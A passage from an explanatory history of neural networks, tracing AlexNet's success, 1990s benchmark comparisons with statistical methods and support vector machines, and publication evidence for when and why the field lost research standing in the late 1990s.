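More than half of the improvement from newer methods came from shifting the images. This barely counts as a later invention, since LeCun's group was using distorted copies by 1998 and could have programmed the shifts in 1989, but it lacked the computing time. The full set of methods needed 80 passes through the training data instead of 23, which would have stretched the original three days of training to almost 12. Dropout and Adam came much later. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step so that the network cannot depend too much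 on any of them. Adam, the method Karpathy used to adjust the weights, sets the size of each adjustment largely automatically.

Faster machines shortened training but did not reduce the errors. Karpathy's laptop trained the copy in about 90 seconds, almost 3,000 times as fast as the Sun. He also tried a large Nvidia graphics processor, the A100, but it was slower than the laptop because the network was too small to keep it busy. CNAPS had the same problem thirty years earlier.

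The experiment probably exaggerates what the newer methods would have achieved on the Postal Service's digits. The later collection has fewer fragments of badly cut digits, and no training method can recover a stroke that is missing from the image. The order of the additions also affects how much each one appears to help, and a difference of five mistakes between two runs could easily be chance.

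### What had changed by 2012

The shortage of examples was the first of the old limits to go. In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet, a collection that grew to 14 million labelled photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. A colleague had told her that she had taken the idea "way too far". Understanding AI reports that she first planned to hire students, but worked out that they would need more than 18 years. Instead, the pictures came from the web, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, labelled them. Three people looked at each picture, making about 42 million judgements over two years.

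Graphics processors provided the computing power. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto trained a speech network on Nvidia's cards, with surprisingly good results. Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy the cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused.

A simpler unit, the rectified unit, solved much of the shrinking gradient problem. It outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is exactly 1 whenever it is active, so a signal can pass back through ten active units without their slopes shrinking it. Poorly chosen weights can still shrink the signal, so their starting values remained important.

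Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever combined these in AlexNet, a convolutional network with rectified units and dropout. They entered it in Li's annual contest, which used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. A program could name five categories for each picture and was marked correct if one of them was right. The 2011 winner, a support vector machine, had barely improved on the 2010 winner. AlexNet was correct on about 85 per cent of the pictures, ten percentage points more than the 2011 winner. After Krizhevsky's talk, LeCun stood up and called the result proof. Within months Google paid $44 million for a company that consisted of Hinton and the two students.

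Training a neural network still took skill in 2012 and afterward. Krizhevsky had to choose his starting weights and step sizes carefully. The Adam training algorithm reduced that work from 2014, and free software packages gradually made techniques known to a few laboratories into default settings.

### Were the ideas right and merely early?

AlexNet's success encouraged the view that the neural network researchers of 1990 had been right and had only lacked data and computers. Understanding AI notes that AlexNet differed little in design from LeNet-5, with eight layers to its seven, but was "simply far larger", with a thousand times as many weights. Karpathy likewise found that the 1989 article read like a modern one. Schmidhuber goes further in *The Deep Learning Artificial Neural Networks (NNs)*, tracing several modern deep learning methods to work in 1990 and 1991, much of it from his own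 group. He has a stake in that claim, but his group's long short-term memory did become a standard method for speech and translation.

The best evidence for this view is a prediction that LeCun and colleagues made in 1998. They wrote that recognition systems would rely more on learning and would improve as data became plentiful, computers got faster and people understood the methods better. They had already measured how additional data helped, and image recognition later developed as they had predicted.

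But their list included better understanding, which popular accounts tend to leave out. Faster computers alone would not have led from the cheque reader to today's systems. AlexNet used rectified units and dropout, and nobody has shown that a network of its size would have won the contest without them. Much deeper networks needed further inventions, such as connections that let signals skip layers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. It lets each word in a text draw directly on any other, so information does not have to pass through a long chain of steps as it does in a recurrent network. Language models are also trained mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which needs no human labels.

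Some later ideas would have been useless in 1990. Karpathy tried a miniature transformer on the digits and could not make it match the old convolutional network. A transformer's advantages appear only with far more data and computing power, so the shortage of both probably delayed the invention of such ideas as well as their use. Researchers in 1990 can hardly be blamed for not discovering what works in large networks, since they could not train them.

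The claim also relies on hindsight. Convolutional networks and backpropagation lasted, but people at the same conferences were just as excited about Hopfield's memories, optical computers and analog chips that were supposed to match a bee soon. An investor in 1990 had no reliable way to tell which of these was early and which was a dead end. Even the right choice took more than twenty years to pay off in full. LeCun's group at AT&T had the right design, a working product and the backing of one of the world's largest companies, yet according to LeCun, most of its members left in early 2002, ten years before AlexNet.

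## Did neural networks beat the methods they were meant to replace?

Banks had scored loan applicants with statistics long before neural networks were on offer, and business forecasters already had several standard methods. A network was worth buying only if it did better than these, which was the point of Richard Feynman's third question to the DARPA panels. In the 1990s several groups of researchers tried to answer that question with experiments.

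### Rocks and metal cylinders

Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski built one of the most cited demonstrations of the boom, a network for classifying sonar echoes. It had to distinguish the echo of a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, from that of a rock of roughly the same shape. MIT Lincoln Laboratory used the network for one of only five illustrations of applications in the overview of the DARPA study.

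Each echo consisted of 60 numbers, one for the energy in each band of frequencies. The network had 60 inputs, 12 hidden units and 2 outputs, one for "cylinder" and one for "rock". Leaving out the thresholds, it had 744 weights (60 × 12 + 12 × 2). Gorman and Sejnowski trained the network on 104 of their 208 echoes, and it classified an average of 90.4 per cent of the other 104 correctly over ten runs. Scott Fahlman, who maintained the data for other researchers, lists their results for networks of several sizes in *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*.

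| Hidden units | Weights | Correct on training echoes (%) | Correct on test echoes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 79.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 124 | 96.2 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 186 | 98.1 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 372 | 99.4 | 89.3 |
| 12 | 744 | 99.8 | 90.4 |
| 24 | 1,488 | 100.0 | 89.2 |

A score on 104 echoes is not very precise. If a classifier has a probability p of being right on each of n new cases, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.904 and n = 104, this is 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent margin of nearly 6 points either way. The scores of all the networks with a hidden layer fall inside that margin, so the experiment cannot show that 12 hidden units are better than 2.

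How Gorman and Sejnowski divided the echoes between training and testing mattered just as much. In their first experiment, they split the echoes at random into 13 groups of 16, trained on 12 groups and tested on the one left over, and repeated this for every group. The network with 12 hidden units scored only 84.7 per cent. It did badly on some groups, presumably because they contained echoes from angles that were rare in the training data. They therefore sorted the echoes into clusters of similar echoes and divided each cluster between training and testing. The score rose by almost 6 points, although the network now trained on 104 echoes instead of 192. Nearly every test echo now closely resembled some of the training echoes, but a ship at sea cannot ensure that the echoes it records will do so.

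They also tried the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new echo the label of the most similar training echo, and it got 82.7 per cent right. Fahlman does not say which division of the data this figure is for, so the network's lead was either 2 points or 8, and 8 points is only eight echoes. Three trained people scored between 88 and 97 per cent, though they may have heard details in the original sound that the 60 numbers leave out.

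### Overfitting

A network overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples that new examples do not share. Its training score keeps rising while its score on new cases stalls or falls. The largest network, in the last row of the table, may have overfit. It had 14 weights for every training echo and got all of those echoes right, but did slightly worse on the test.

Torres-Moreno and Gordon (2009), in *An optimal linear separator for the Sonar Signals Classification task*, give a clearer case with a much simpler machine. They trained a single threshold unit, with 60 weights and a threshold, until it classified all 104 training echoes correctly. It then misclassified 20 of the 104 test echoes. When they swapped the training and test sets, it misclassified 24.

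The perfect training score was very little evidence that the unit had learned a real difference between the echoes. In 1965 Thomas Cover of Stanford worked out the chance that a single unit can separate points labelled at random. For 104 points and 61 adjustable numbers, it equals the chance of getting at most 60 heads in 103 coin tosses, which is about 96 per cent. The unit would therefore almost certainly have separated the training echoes even if their labels had been random. But Torres-Moreno and Gordon also found one setting of the adjustable numbers that separates all 208 echoes, and the chance that such a setting exists for 208 random labels is far below one in a million. The two sets of echoes did differ in a way that a single unit could express, but 104 examples were too few to identify that difference accurately.

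Their result also weakens the case for the hidden layer. Gorman and Sejnowski's networks without one got 73.1 per cent of the test echoes right, while Torres-Moreno and Gordon's single unit got 81 per cent. So almost half of the hidden layer's 17-point lead came from training the simpler machine badly. This flaw is common when people present a new method, because they work much harder on their own method than on its rivals.

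Even a good score on held-back examples can mislead if all the examples come from one source. Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008) retells a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that found every tank in a set of woodland photographs and then failed on new ones. The photographs with tanks had cloudy skies and the others had blue skies, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The sonar data had a similar weakness because the echoes came from very few objects on one site. Splitting them into training and test sets could not show how the network would do with a different mine.

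### Forecasting contests

In a fair contest between forecasting methods, the organisers keep the answers secret and experts in each method prepare the entries. Gershenfeld and Weigend (1993) organised one through the Santa Fe Institute. They wrote that the use of neural networks for forecasting was hampered by unreliable results and by the difficulty of comparing new techniques with mature ones. In the main test, entrants received 1,000 measurements of a laser's fluctuating brightness and had to predict the next 100.

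Eric Wan of Stanford won with a neural network. *Time Series Prediction by Using a Connectionist Network with Internal Delay Lines* (Wan, 1994) describes a network in which each connection has one weight for the present signal and one for each of several earlier signals, instead of a single weight. The connection passes on w0·x(t) + w1·x(t − 1) + w2·x(t − 2) and so on, so a unit can respond to the recent shape of the series as well as its latest value. To predict 100 steps ahead, such a network predicts one value, uses it as input in place of a measurement, and predicts the next.

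The laser suited this approach because it follows a fixed physical law and gives a clean record. In a later contest at Leuven in Belgium, entrants received a similar kind of series, 2,000 values from a simulated electronic circuit, and had to predict the next 200. James McNames won against 16 other entries without using a neural network. His program looked for earlier stretches of the series that resembled the latest one and based its predictions on what had come after them.

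Business data are shorter and messier. *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts* tested networks on series from a well-known 1982 forecasting competition, in which specialists had prepared the forecasts for each traditional method. Across 104 series, networks did significantly better than the traditional methods on monthly and quarterly data. On annual data they were roughly level with the Box–Jenkins method, a standard statistical technique. Annual series are usually the shortest, so this fits the idea that networks need more examples.

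*Time series forecasting with neural networks* describes more trouble with a single classic series, the monthly number of airline passengers. Some training runs failed to converge, and others could stop in a local minimum. A network could also overfit, matching past data closely but forecasting badly.

In 1998 Monica Adya and Fred Collopy reviewed 48 studies of business forecasting with neural networks, all from 1988 to 1994. They could not use 26 of them as evidence, which may matter more than the results of the other 22. Of those 22, 18 favoured networks. However, half of the 22 used imperfectly built networks, and Adya and Collopy counted them because the networks had won anyway. Leaving out imperfect networks that lost is defensible, since their losses prove little, but it biases the total towards networks.

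### Twenty-two data sets

The largest comparison of the period was StatLog, a project of the European Community. Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor (1994), in *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification*, report how 23 methods did on 22 data sets, including credit records, satellite images, medical cases and machine faults. They divided the methods into three families and listed the five best for each data set.

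| Family | Methods | First places (of 22) | Top-five places (of 110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 8 | 15 | 49 |
| Decision trees and rules | 9 | 6 | 35 |
| Neural networks | 6 | 1 | 26 |

Neural networks made up 26 per cent of the methods and took 24 per cent of the top-five places, about what chance would give. One of the six ran on only seven data sets, so they did slightly better than this suggests. Almost half of their places went to DIPOL92, a hybrid that could equally have been classed as a statistical method. Ordinary backpropagation reached the top five four times but never came first. The only first place went to a network whose hidden units measure how close an input is to typical examples. Its error rate on a set of DNA sequences was 4.1 per cent, against 8.8 per cent for backpropagation.

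The book concludes that networks have "either the best or near to best predictive performance in nearly all cases", but its tables are much less favourable to them. The claim holds on some data sets if one takes whichever network did best. In telling vehicles apart by their outlines, for instance, the best network, DIPOL92, had an error rate of 15.1 per cent, compared with 15.0 for the best method overall. But on a set of technical data, the best network had an error rate of 19.2 per cent, while a decision tree had 9.0. Someone with a new problem also has to choose one of the six networks before seeing the results.

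Networks did worst where some mistakes were more serious than others. On a set of head injury cases, the best statistical method had an average penalty for errors of 18.0, and backpropagation had 21.5. The network that had done best on the DNA data had 63.1, worse than the 44.1 from declaring every patient seriously ill. Its training, like that of most of the networks, weighted all errors equally.

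Networks also took much more work to set up, and users got almost no help in finding out what had gone wrong. Yet on both versions of StatLog's handwritten digit data, backpropagation did worse than quadratic discriminants, an old statistical method. On one version, its error rate was 4.9 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for quadratic discriminants. Michie and colleagues asked whether the extra effort brought any real advantage.

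The digit test also understated what networks could do. The original images had 256 pixels each, and most of the programs could not handle 10,000 such images on a machine with 8 megabytes of memory. StatLog therefore used summaries, one of which reduced each digit to a 4 by 4 grid of numbers. Nearest-neighbour classification made 4.7 per cent errors on these grids, and backpropagation made 8.0 per cent. The Bell Labs network had succeeded by applying the same weights to small patches all over an image, and a 4 by 4 grid is smaller than one of those patches. StatLog is good evidence about the standard networks that an engineer could buy or download, but it provides little evidence about a network that experts had designed for one task. The book warns that an expert can get radically different results from the same method.

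### What researchers did not compare

In *A Quantitative Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (1996), the computer scientist Lutz Prechelt examined how researchers tested their own inventions. He reviewed 190 articles on learning methods published in four leading neural network journals in 1993 and 1994. He distinguished real data from "realistic" data, such as a good simulation of a robot arm, and from toy problems, such as the exclusive-or function.

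Prechelt found that 29 per cent of the articles used neither real nor realistic data, and 65 per cent used no real data. A third did not compare the new method with any existing one. He then proposed a very modest standard, which required tests on at least two real or realistic problems and a comparison with at least one rival method. Seventy-eight per cent of the articles failed to meet it.

He did all the counting himself and nobody checked it, but only enormous errors would change the conclusion. If anything, his figures make the field look better than it was, because he counted a comparison with any known method, including another neural network. An article that compared one version of backpropagation with another met that criterion, so the share that included a comparison with a statistical method must have been smaller.

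Neural network research was not unusually careless. An earlier study by Prechelt and others measured how much space computer science articles devoted to experiments, and one of the same four journals scored far above average. But the field's carelessness meant that a company could not learn from the journals which method to use.

### What DARPA found

DARPA's programme of the late 1980s and 1990s was supposed to settle the question for military uses. According to Alspector and Dietterich, evaluations in speech recognition, target recognition and sonar detection "showed clear superiority" for neural networks. The claim is hard to weigh because they give no scores, test sizes or names of the rival methods, and Alspector had been working on neural network chips at the time. It may well be right about particular tasks, since DARPA could pay for larger data sets and for people who knew how to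 train a network, both of which StatLog lacked.

The later choices of the armed forces and other agencies don't settle the question either, because they often dropped networks for reasons other than test results. Defense One describes a network that diagnosed engine faults in Abrams tanks from 30 sensors. Its developer, Lars Kangas, produced three working generations before the project lost its funding in 2002, after what he called "a change in command and other things". At the US standards institute NIST, a project on detecting toxic chemicals in the air went back to statistics when Barani Raman replaced another scientist. Raman objected that networks get stuck in local minima and can give different results from the same data.

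### The widest margin

Raman's two complaints do not apply to the support vector machine, the method that many researchers turned to instead. Much of it came from Bell Labs, where LeCun's group was building its digit readers. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, traces the idea to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the Soviet Union in 1963. Vapnik moved to Bell Labs in 1990. There he worked with Isabelle Guyon, who helped extend the method to curved boundaries in 1992, and with Corinna Cortes, who helped make it tolerate a few misplaced examples in 1995.

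Suppose a machine has to separate two classes on a line, with examples of the first at 1 and 2 and examples of the second at 6 and 9. Any threshold between 2 and 6 separates them without mistakes. Rosenblatt's rule stops at the first one it finds, which might be 2.1, and would then misclassify a new example of the first class at 2.2. A support vector machine puts the threshold at 4, as far as possible from both classes. Only the examples at 2 and 6, called the support vectors, determine this threshold, so moving the example at 9 to 90 would not change it.

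With many inputs, the boundary is the set of points where w·x + b = 0. Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b a constant. If y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, training the machine means finding the smallest w that satisfies y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example. The gap between the classes is 2/|w|, so the smallest w gives the widest gap. Like a bowl, this problem has only one lowest point, so two people with the same data and settings will get the same machine.

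Straight boundaries cannot solve problems such as exclusive or unless the machine receives an additional input. With the product x1x2 as a third input, the rule "x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 exceeds 0.5" gives the right answer in all four cases. A hidden layer has to learn a useful combination of this kind, while a support vector machine is given all of them. A 256-pixel image has about 186 million products of up to four pixels.

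The machine can find and use the boundary without computing these products. It needs only a kernel, which is a measure of the similarity between two examples. For two images x and z, one kernel is (x·z + 1)⁴. Computing it takes 256 multiplications, some additions and a fourth power. The result is exactly what one would get by computing all 186 million products for each image, multiplying each product for x by the matching product for z, and adding the results with suitable weights.

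A machine with 186 million weights ought to overfit badly. Vapnik's theory explained why it need not. The theory measures a machine's capacity, h, as the largest number of points that it can separate under every possible labelling. With n training examples, it guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate on new cases exceeds the training error by no more than

√[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln 80) / n].

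A wide margin keeps the capacity low, however many inputs there are, but the guarantee is extremely loose. For a single unit with 60 inputs, the capacity h is 61, and with the 104 sonar echoes the formula gives a maximum error rate of 116 per cent. Reducing the formula's allowance for extra error to 10 percentage points would take about 52,000 echoes. Practitioners could rarely use the number, but they could use the theory to decide what to aim for, and backpropagation had nothing comparable. Alspector and Dietterich count this mathematical foundation among the main attractions. They add that any guarantee assumed the inputs had already been chosen, and people usually had to design them by hand.

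### Fifteen digits in ten thousand

LeCun's group compared the methods directly in its 1998 article. On 10,000 handwritten test digits, the convolutional network LeNet-5 made 0.95 per cent errors and a support vector machine 1.1 per cent. The difference, 95 mistakes against 110, could be due to chance alone. When altered copies of the digits were added to the training data, both made 0.8 per cent errors. The network needed much less computation, about 400,000 multiply-and-add steps per digit against some 14 million for the support vector machine, although a compressed version of the support vector machine needed only 650,000.

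So support vector machines, which displaced neural networks, matched but did not beat the best of them on their best-known task, recognizing handwritten digits. They did so with far less design work. LeNet-5's design drew on years of thought about images, while the basic support vector machine did not use the fact that the inputs formed a picture. Shuffling the pixels of every digit in the same way would have left its score unchanged but lowered the network's. A researcher with medical records or web pages, and no idea what the right network would look like, could choose a kernel and one or two settings and expect a good result. Thorsten Joachims showed this in 1998 for sorting texts into categories.

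Ironically, support vector machines resembled Rosenblatt's perceptron, which had also combined a fixed first stage with a trainable last one. Scaruffi notes that a support vector machine can be viewed as a network with one hidden layer, made of its support vectors. Researchers had given up learning the hidden layer, which had been the main attraction in 1986, for a method they could rely on.

### The defenders' reply

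People who stayed with neural networks argued that the tests were too small. A method with many free parameters needs many examples to set them, so if every test uses only a few hundred or a few thousand, simpler methods have an advantage that would disappear with more data. Dennis Braunreiter, a chief scientist at the defence contractor SAIC, told Defense One in 2008 that networks had disappointed partly for lack of data, and that the internet was ending the shortage.

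The evidence of the 1990s mostly fits this. Networks did better on monthly series than on annual ones, and LeNet-5 was still improving when its 60,000 training digits ran out. But counting parameters is too crude a measure, since support vector machines did well with millions of implicit weights by keeping the margin wide. The data could also lack detail. StatLog had thousands of digits, but the networks still lost because its 4 by 4 grids had removed detail that a hidden layer might have learned from. The reply also didn't help a bank or a laboratory in 1995, which had to choose a method for the data it already had.

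Larger datasets eventually exposed a weakness in the support vector machine. Its kernel compares examples in pairs. The 104 sonar echoes make 5,356 pairs, the 60,000 digits make 1.8 billion, and the 1.2 million photographs in the 2012 image contest make 720 billion. For a network of a given size, the computation for one pass through the data grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

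## How large was the bust, and when did it happen?

Nobody measured the bust while it was happening. Olazaran's counts of the boom are the fullest, but they end in December 1990. By then, Olazaran reports, the field had several new journals, an international society that had grown from 1,200 members to 3,500 in about two years, and an estimated 300 companies selling neural network products worldwide. Nobody appears to have published matching figures for 1995 or 2000. The later evidence, which consists of publication databases, a remark by the organisers of one conference, and people's memories, suggests two declines at different times. Companies and their customers were disappointed in the early 1990s, while the field's loss of research standing began around 1995 and was plain by 2000.

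### Papers in the early 1990s

Noyons and van Raan (1996), in *Actor Analysis in Neural Network Research*, searched INSPEC, a database of physics, electronics and computing publications. They found 21,437 publications from 1989 to 1993 that mentioned neural networks in the title, abstract or index terms. They gave totals only for overlapping pairs of years, but the single years can be calculated from these. The pairs 1989–90 and 1991–92 contain 5,907 and 10,778 publications, which leaves 4,752 for 1993. Subtracting that from the 1992–93 total gives the figure for 1992, and repeating the step gives the earlier years.

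| Year | Publications | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 2,157 | |
| 1990 | 3,750 | +74% |
| 1991 | 5,091 | +36% |
| 1992 | 5,687 | +12% |
| 1993 | 4,752 | −16% |

Research output therefore more than doubled in the years when the companies were running into trouble. Growth was slowing quickly, but the fall in 1993 may not be real. Databases add many publications months late, and 935 late entries, about a sixth of a year's output, would be enough to erase it. *Monitoring Scientific Developments from a Dynamic Perspective* (Noyons and van Raan, 1998), a companion article, still called neural networks a "rapidly growing research field", but that description rests on the same data, so it doesn't show that the growth lasted until 1998.

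The INSPEC figures also show that counts can mislead. The share of publications in a group of subject codes labelled "expert systems" fell from 73 per cent in 1989–90 to 12 per cent in 1992–93. This happened because INSPEC changed its codes and gave neural networks their own categories, not because researchers had abandoned anything.

### A shrinking share

Later years have no yearly totals like these, only estimates of how much of the literature dealt with neural networks. *Topic Space Trajectories* (Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika, 2020) used a program to sort about 61,000 machine learning abstracts from 32 conferences and journals into 22 topics, based on the words they contained. In the late 1980s, the topics with the largest shares were planning and reasoning, the design of neural networks, and networks closer to biology. The shares of all three fell over the following years, while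 those of support vector machines and other subjects grew.

A topic's share of papers can fall even as the number of papers about it grows. If 300 of 1,000 papers are about neural networks in one year and 400 of 2,500 in a later one, the share falls from 30 to 16 per cent while the number rises by a third. Something like this probably happened here, because the collection includes large new sources from 2001, among them a conference on the World Wide Web. The shares of planning and reasoning, which were central to symbolic AI, also fell, so part of the decline in neural networks' share reflects the field's spread into other topics.

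The NIPS conference gives a cleaner test, since new conferences cannot dilute its contents. Its papers moved steadily away from both neural network topics and turned back around 2010, according to Schaefermeier and colleagues. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) gives similar dates from a different method. It puts neural networks out of favour at the conference from about 1999 to 2013, with Bayesian methods dominant from 2006 to 2015. (Bayesian methods express beliefs as probabilities and update them as data arrive.)

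These programs detect vocabulary, which changes over time. *Clustering and Model Selection via Penalized Likelihood for Different-sized Categorical Data Vectors* (2017) sorted NIPS articles from 1987 to 2015 and found a constant decline in the topic of neural network architecture, even though deep learning was coming to dominate the conference by 2015. The paper suggests that researchers began using new words for neural networks around 2011. Since the measure missed this revival, it may also have exaggerated the earlier decline.

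One set of figures seems to contradict this. In *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI from the Web of Science, an index covering all the sciences. Their chart of academic influence shows neural networks overtaking symbolic AI in the mid-1990s and staying ahead. Yet the same article describes 1995 to 2007 as a period when support for neural networks was very rare and conferences refused papers on them.

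Both can be true, because the chart compares neural networks with symbolic AI, which was in steep decline, and not with support vector machines or Bayesian methods. The search terms also included "artificial neural network", a phrase that engineers, chemists and doctors used when they applied networks to their own problems, and the chart counts their papers the same as those by machine learning specialists. The chart also counts cited publications, which Cardon and colleagues collected in 2018. It probably includes citations from the deep learning boom, in which case the later success of neural networks raises the figures for the 1990s.

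### The words "neural networks" in a title

The most quoted evidence of the bust comes from a 2003 paper, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. In it, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote that neural networks had been "extremely popular in the early 1990s" but had fallen out of favour in research over the previous five years. They added that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS had pointed out that the term "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance, while "support vector machines", "Bayesian networks" and "variational methods" (a family of approximations used in Bayesian work) were positively correlated with it.

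Reviewers therefore accepted papers with "neural networks" in the title less often than others. Simard and colleagues don't say how large the difference was. The difference also doesn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced against the term. Suppose experienced authors and newcomers each submit 100 papers, and reviewers accept 40 per cent of the experienced authors' papers and 10 per cent of the newcomers'. If 20 of the experienced authors' papers and 60 of the newcomers' have the term in the title, reviewers who ignore titles will accept 17.5 per cent of the papers with the term and 30 per cent of those without it. Something similar may have happened at NIPS if the strongest researchers had already moved to other subjects or chosen more specific titles.

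Even on that reading, the remark is good evidence that the field had lost standing, since ambitious researchers had stopped using its name at a conference named after it. The remark probably also sped up the change, because it gave authors who heard it an obvious reason to avoid the name in their next title, and each such choice slightly lowered later counts of "neural network" papers.

Neural networks lost standing despite good results. In the same article, Simard and colleagues reported a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.4 per cent on the standard test of handwritten digits, the best anyone had achieved, compared with 0.6 per cent for the best support vector machine they listed. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a combination of neural networks also won a contest that NIPS itself held in 2003 with secret test data.

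### New and exciting in 1995

Thomas Haigh remembers the middle of the decade differently. He writes in *Communications of the ACM* that computer scientists saw neural networks as "an old, discredited thing" in the late 1970s and "a new, exciting thing" in the mid-1990s. Haigh was then a student at Manchester University, where two of the seven members of the AI group worked on neural networks. Students who started a year after him were taught about neural networks in an ordinary second-year course. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave the subject one of the 27 chapters in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which soon became the standard textbook. The textbooks of the 1980s had no chapters on it.

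Haigh's account fits the other evidence if teaching ran several years behind research. Most computer science departments had taken no part in the boom, which drew on electrical engineers, physicists and psychologists. Their students began to hear about neural networks just as some specialists were starting to leave the field. Teaching was similarly slow to reflect the decline. Understanding AI's writer took Princeton's AI course in autumn 2008, and the lecture and textbook gave him the impression that neural networks "had become a backwater".

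Haigh also reports that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. The two general conferences that dominated AI in the 1980s focused mainly on symbolic AI, so this decline doesn't show when the neural network bust happened, although people often use it to date the bust. Attendance at the general conferences was already falling when the neural network conference in San Diego grew to 2,200 people in 1988.

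### Two dates

"Early 1990s" describes the companies' troubles fairly well. Nestor's revenue fell by a tenth in the year to June 1992, and Intel gave up its part in their joint chip about two years later. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) cites a 1997 account of how companies in the 1990s had come to associate AI with "overhype and underachievement". But nobody published yearly revenue for the whole industry, so the size of the commercial bust can't be measured reliably. The clearest measure is how far the industry fell short of forecasts, such as the prediction of an almost $10 billion market in 1998.

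Even commercial results were mixed, since HNC and Neuromedical Systems both went public in 1995. A general fall in neural network stocks was hardly possible in the early 1990s, because few of the companies were publicly traded. The heavy losses came later and hit particular firms.

The research decline came later too. Cardon and colleagues date it from 1995, Simard and colleagues from about 1998, and the 2025 analysis of NIPS papers from about 1999. These dates are close enough to suggest a gradual change in the second half of the decade. Neural networks went from the main subject to a minor one at the leading machine learning conferences, but people in engineering and the applied sciences probably continued to use them in growing numbers.

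### Why it happened

Sales suffered before research did, as they would have if disappointed buyers had brought down the whole field, but the connection between the two declines is weak. In the mid-1990s, banks were starting to use the Bell Labs cheque reader and HNC was signing up the large card issuers, so neural networks were earning more money than before just as researchers turned away from them. Disappointed buyers explain why many small companies failed, but researchers complained about mathematics and methods, not products.

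The United States was in recession from July 1990 to March 1991. This may have hurt small firms that sold experimental software, because customers can easily postpone buying it. But the effects of a recession should fade after it ends, and Nestor's revenue fell in the twelve months that began after this one had ended. The number of publications also rose by 36 per cent in 1991.

Defence cuts look more promising as an explanation. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) concluded that the growth of AI research had depended largely on public money, with most of the federal share coming from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which had spent more than $1 billion, faded away in the early 1990s, according to War on the Rocks. However, that programme dated from 1983, before the boom, and DARPA had approved only $33 million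 for its separate neural network programme. Olazaran mentions that budget cuts caused some problems for this 28-month programme too, but according to Alspector and Dietterich, DARPA followed it with a full programme. A shortage of grants also cannot explain why reviewers preferred support vector machines, whose inventors needed grants too.

The neural network field grew faster than ever from about 1987, when the AI companies began to collapse. If fallout from the failure of expert systems caused the bust, it should have hit the field then. Defense Media Network even lists "neural networks" among the terms that replaced "AI" once that name had become an embarrassment. The fallout may have done harm later, since investors and managers who had lost money on one kind of AI had reason to distrust another. Haigh describes a lasting stigma, which led people to present neural networks as machine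 learning and avoid the older name.

If better rival methods caused the decline, it should have started after those methods appeared and been steepest among the specialists who compared them. This matches the record well. Support vector machines reached their practical form between 1992 and 1995, and *Deep Nets* (2018) notes that neural networks declined as support vector machines rose. The finding about NIPS submission titles shows the same substitution within a single year.

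The best neural networks were at least as accurate as support vector machines at recognizing digits, though, so calling the latter "better" needs qualification. Support vector machines had the advantage of being predictable, because training one is a "convex" problem, with a single best solution, and training a neural network is not. A French deep learning pioneer told Cardon and colleagues that reviewers had objected for years: "they're not convex!" Simard and colleagues blamed neural networks' loss of popularity on a related belief, that only "arcane black magic" could get good results from them. They recommended leaving out many of the complicated techniques in use, some of which they thought had been necessary only because computers were slow.

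The last explanation is that statistics and "data mining" (searching large business databases for useful patterns) absorbed neural networks. In that case, the name should have become rarer while the methods remained in use, often combined with others. HNC fit this pattern when it began to sell "predictive software solutions". The 2025 analysis identifies a group of NIPS papers that merged the neural and Bayesian approaches and were most common from about 2003 to 2011. The winner of the 2003 contest also combined the two, training its neural networks with Bayesian methods. Cardon and colleagues add that companies working with large amounts of data borrowed freely from machine learning without worrying about how their methods related to AI.

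Absorption accounts for only part of the apparent decline. Simard and colleagues, who were still working on neural networks under that name, wrote that research on them had slowed. Rival methods best explain why neural networks lost standing among researchers, and absorption explains why neural network methods survived that loss so well. The companies failed for a different reason, most likely that their buyers were disappointed.

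### The years in the wilderness

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. The usual account of the bust focuses on their persistence. According to Understanding AI, Hinton promoted neural networks for decades "despite near-universal skepticism". Fei-Fei Li, who built ImageNet, recalled that in 2012 most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

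Cardon and colleagues collected harsher memories from three unnamed French researchers. A computer vision specialist recalled that when LeCun was a guest at his laboratory, people had to make an effort to eat with LeCun and "nobody wanted to go". The specialist said that until 2010 nobody who admitted to making a neural network could publish a paper, and that only five laboratories in the world could get such networks to work.

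LeCun and his allies thought their critics were following a fashion, which he called "convexitis". After NIPS refused their papers in 2007, they held their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel. LeCun gave a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", in which he argued that when a method works in experiments but no theorem guarantees that it will, the problem is with the theory.

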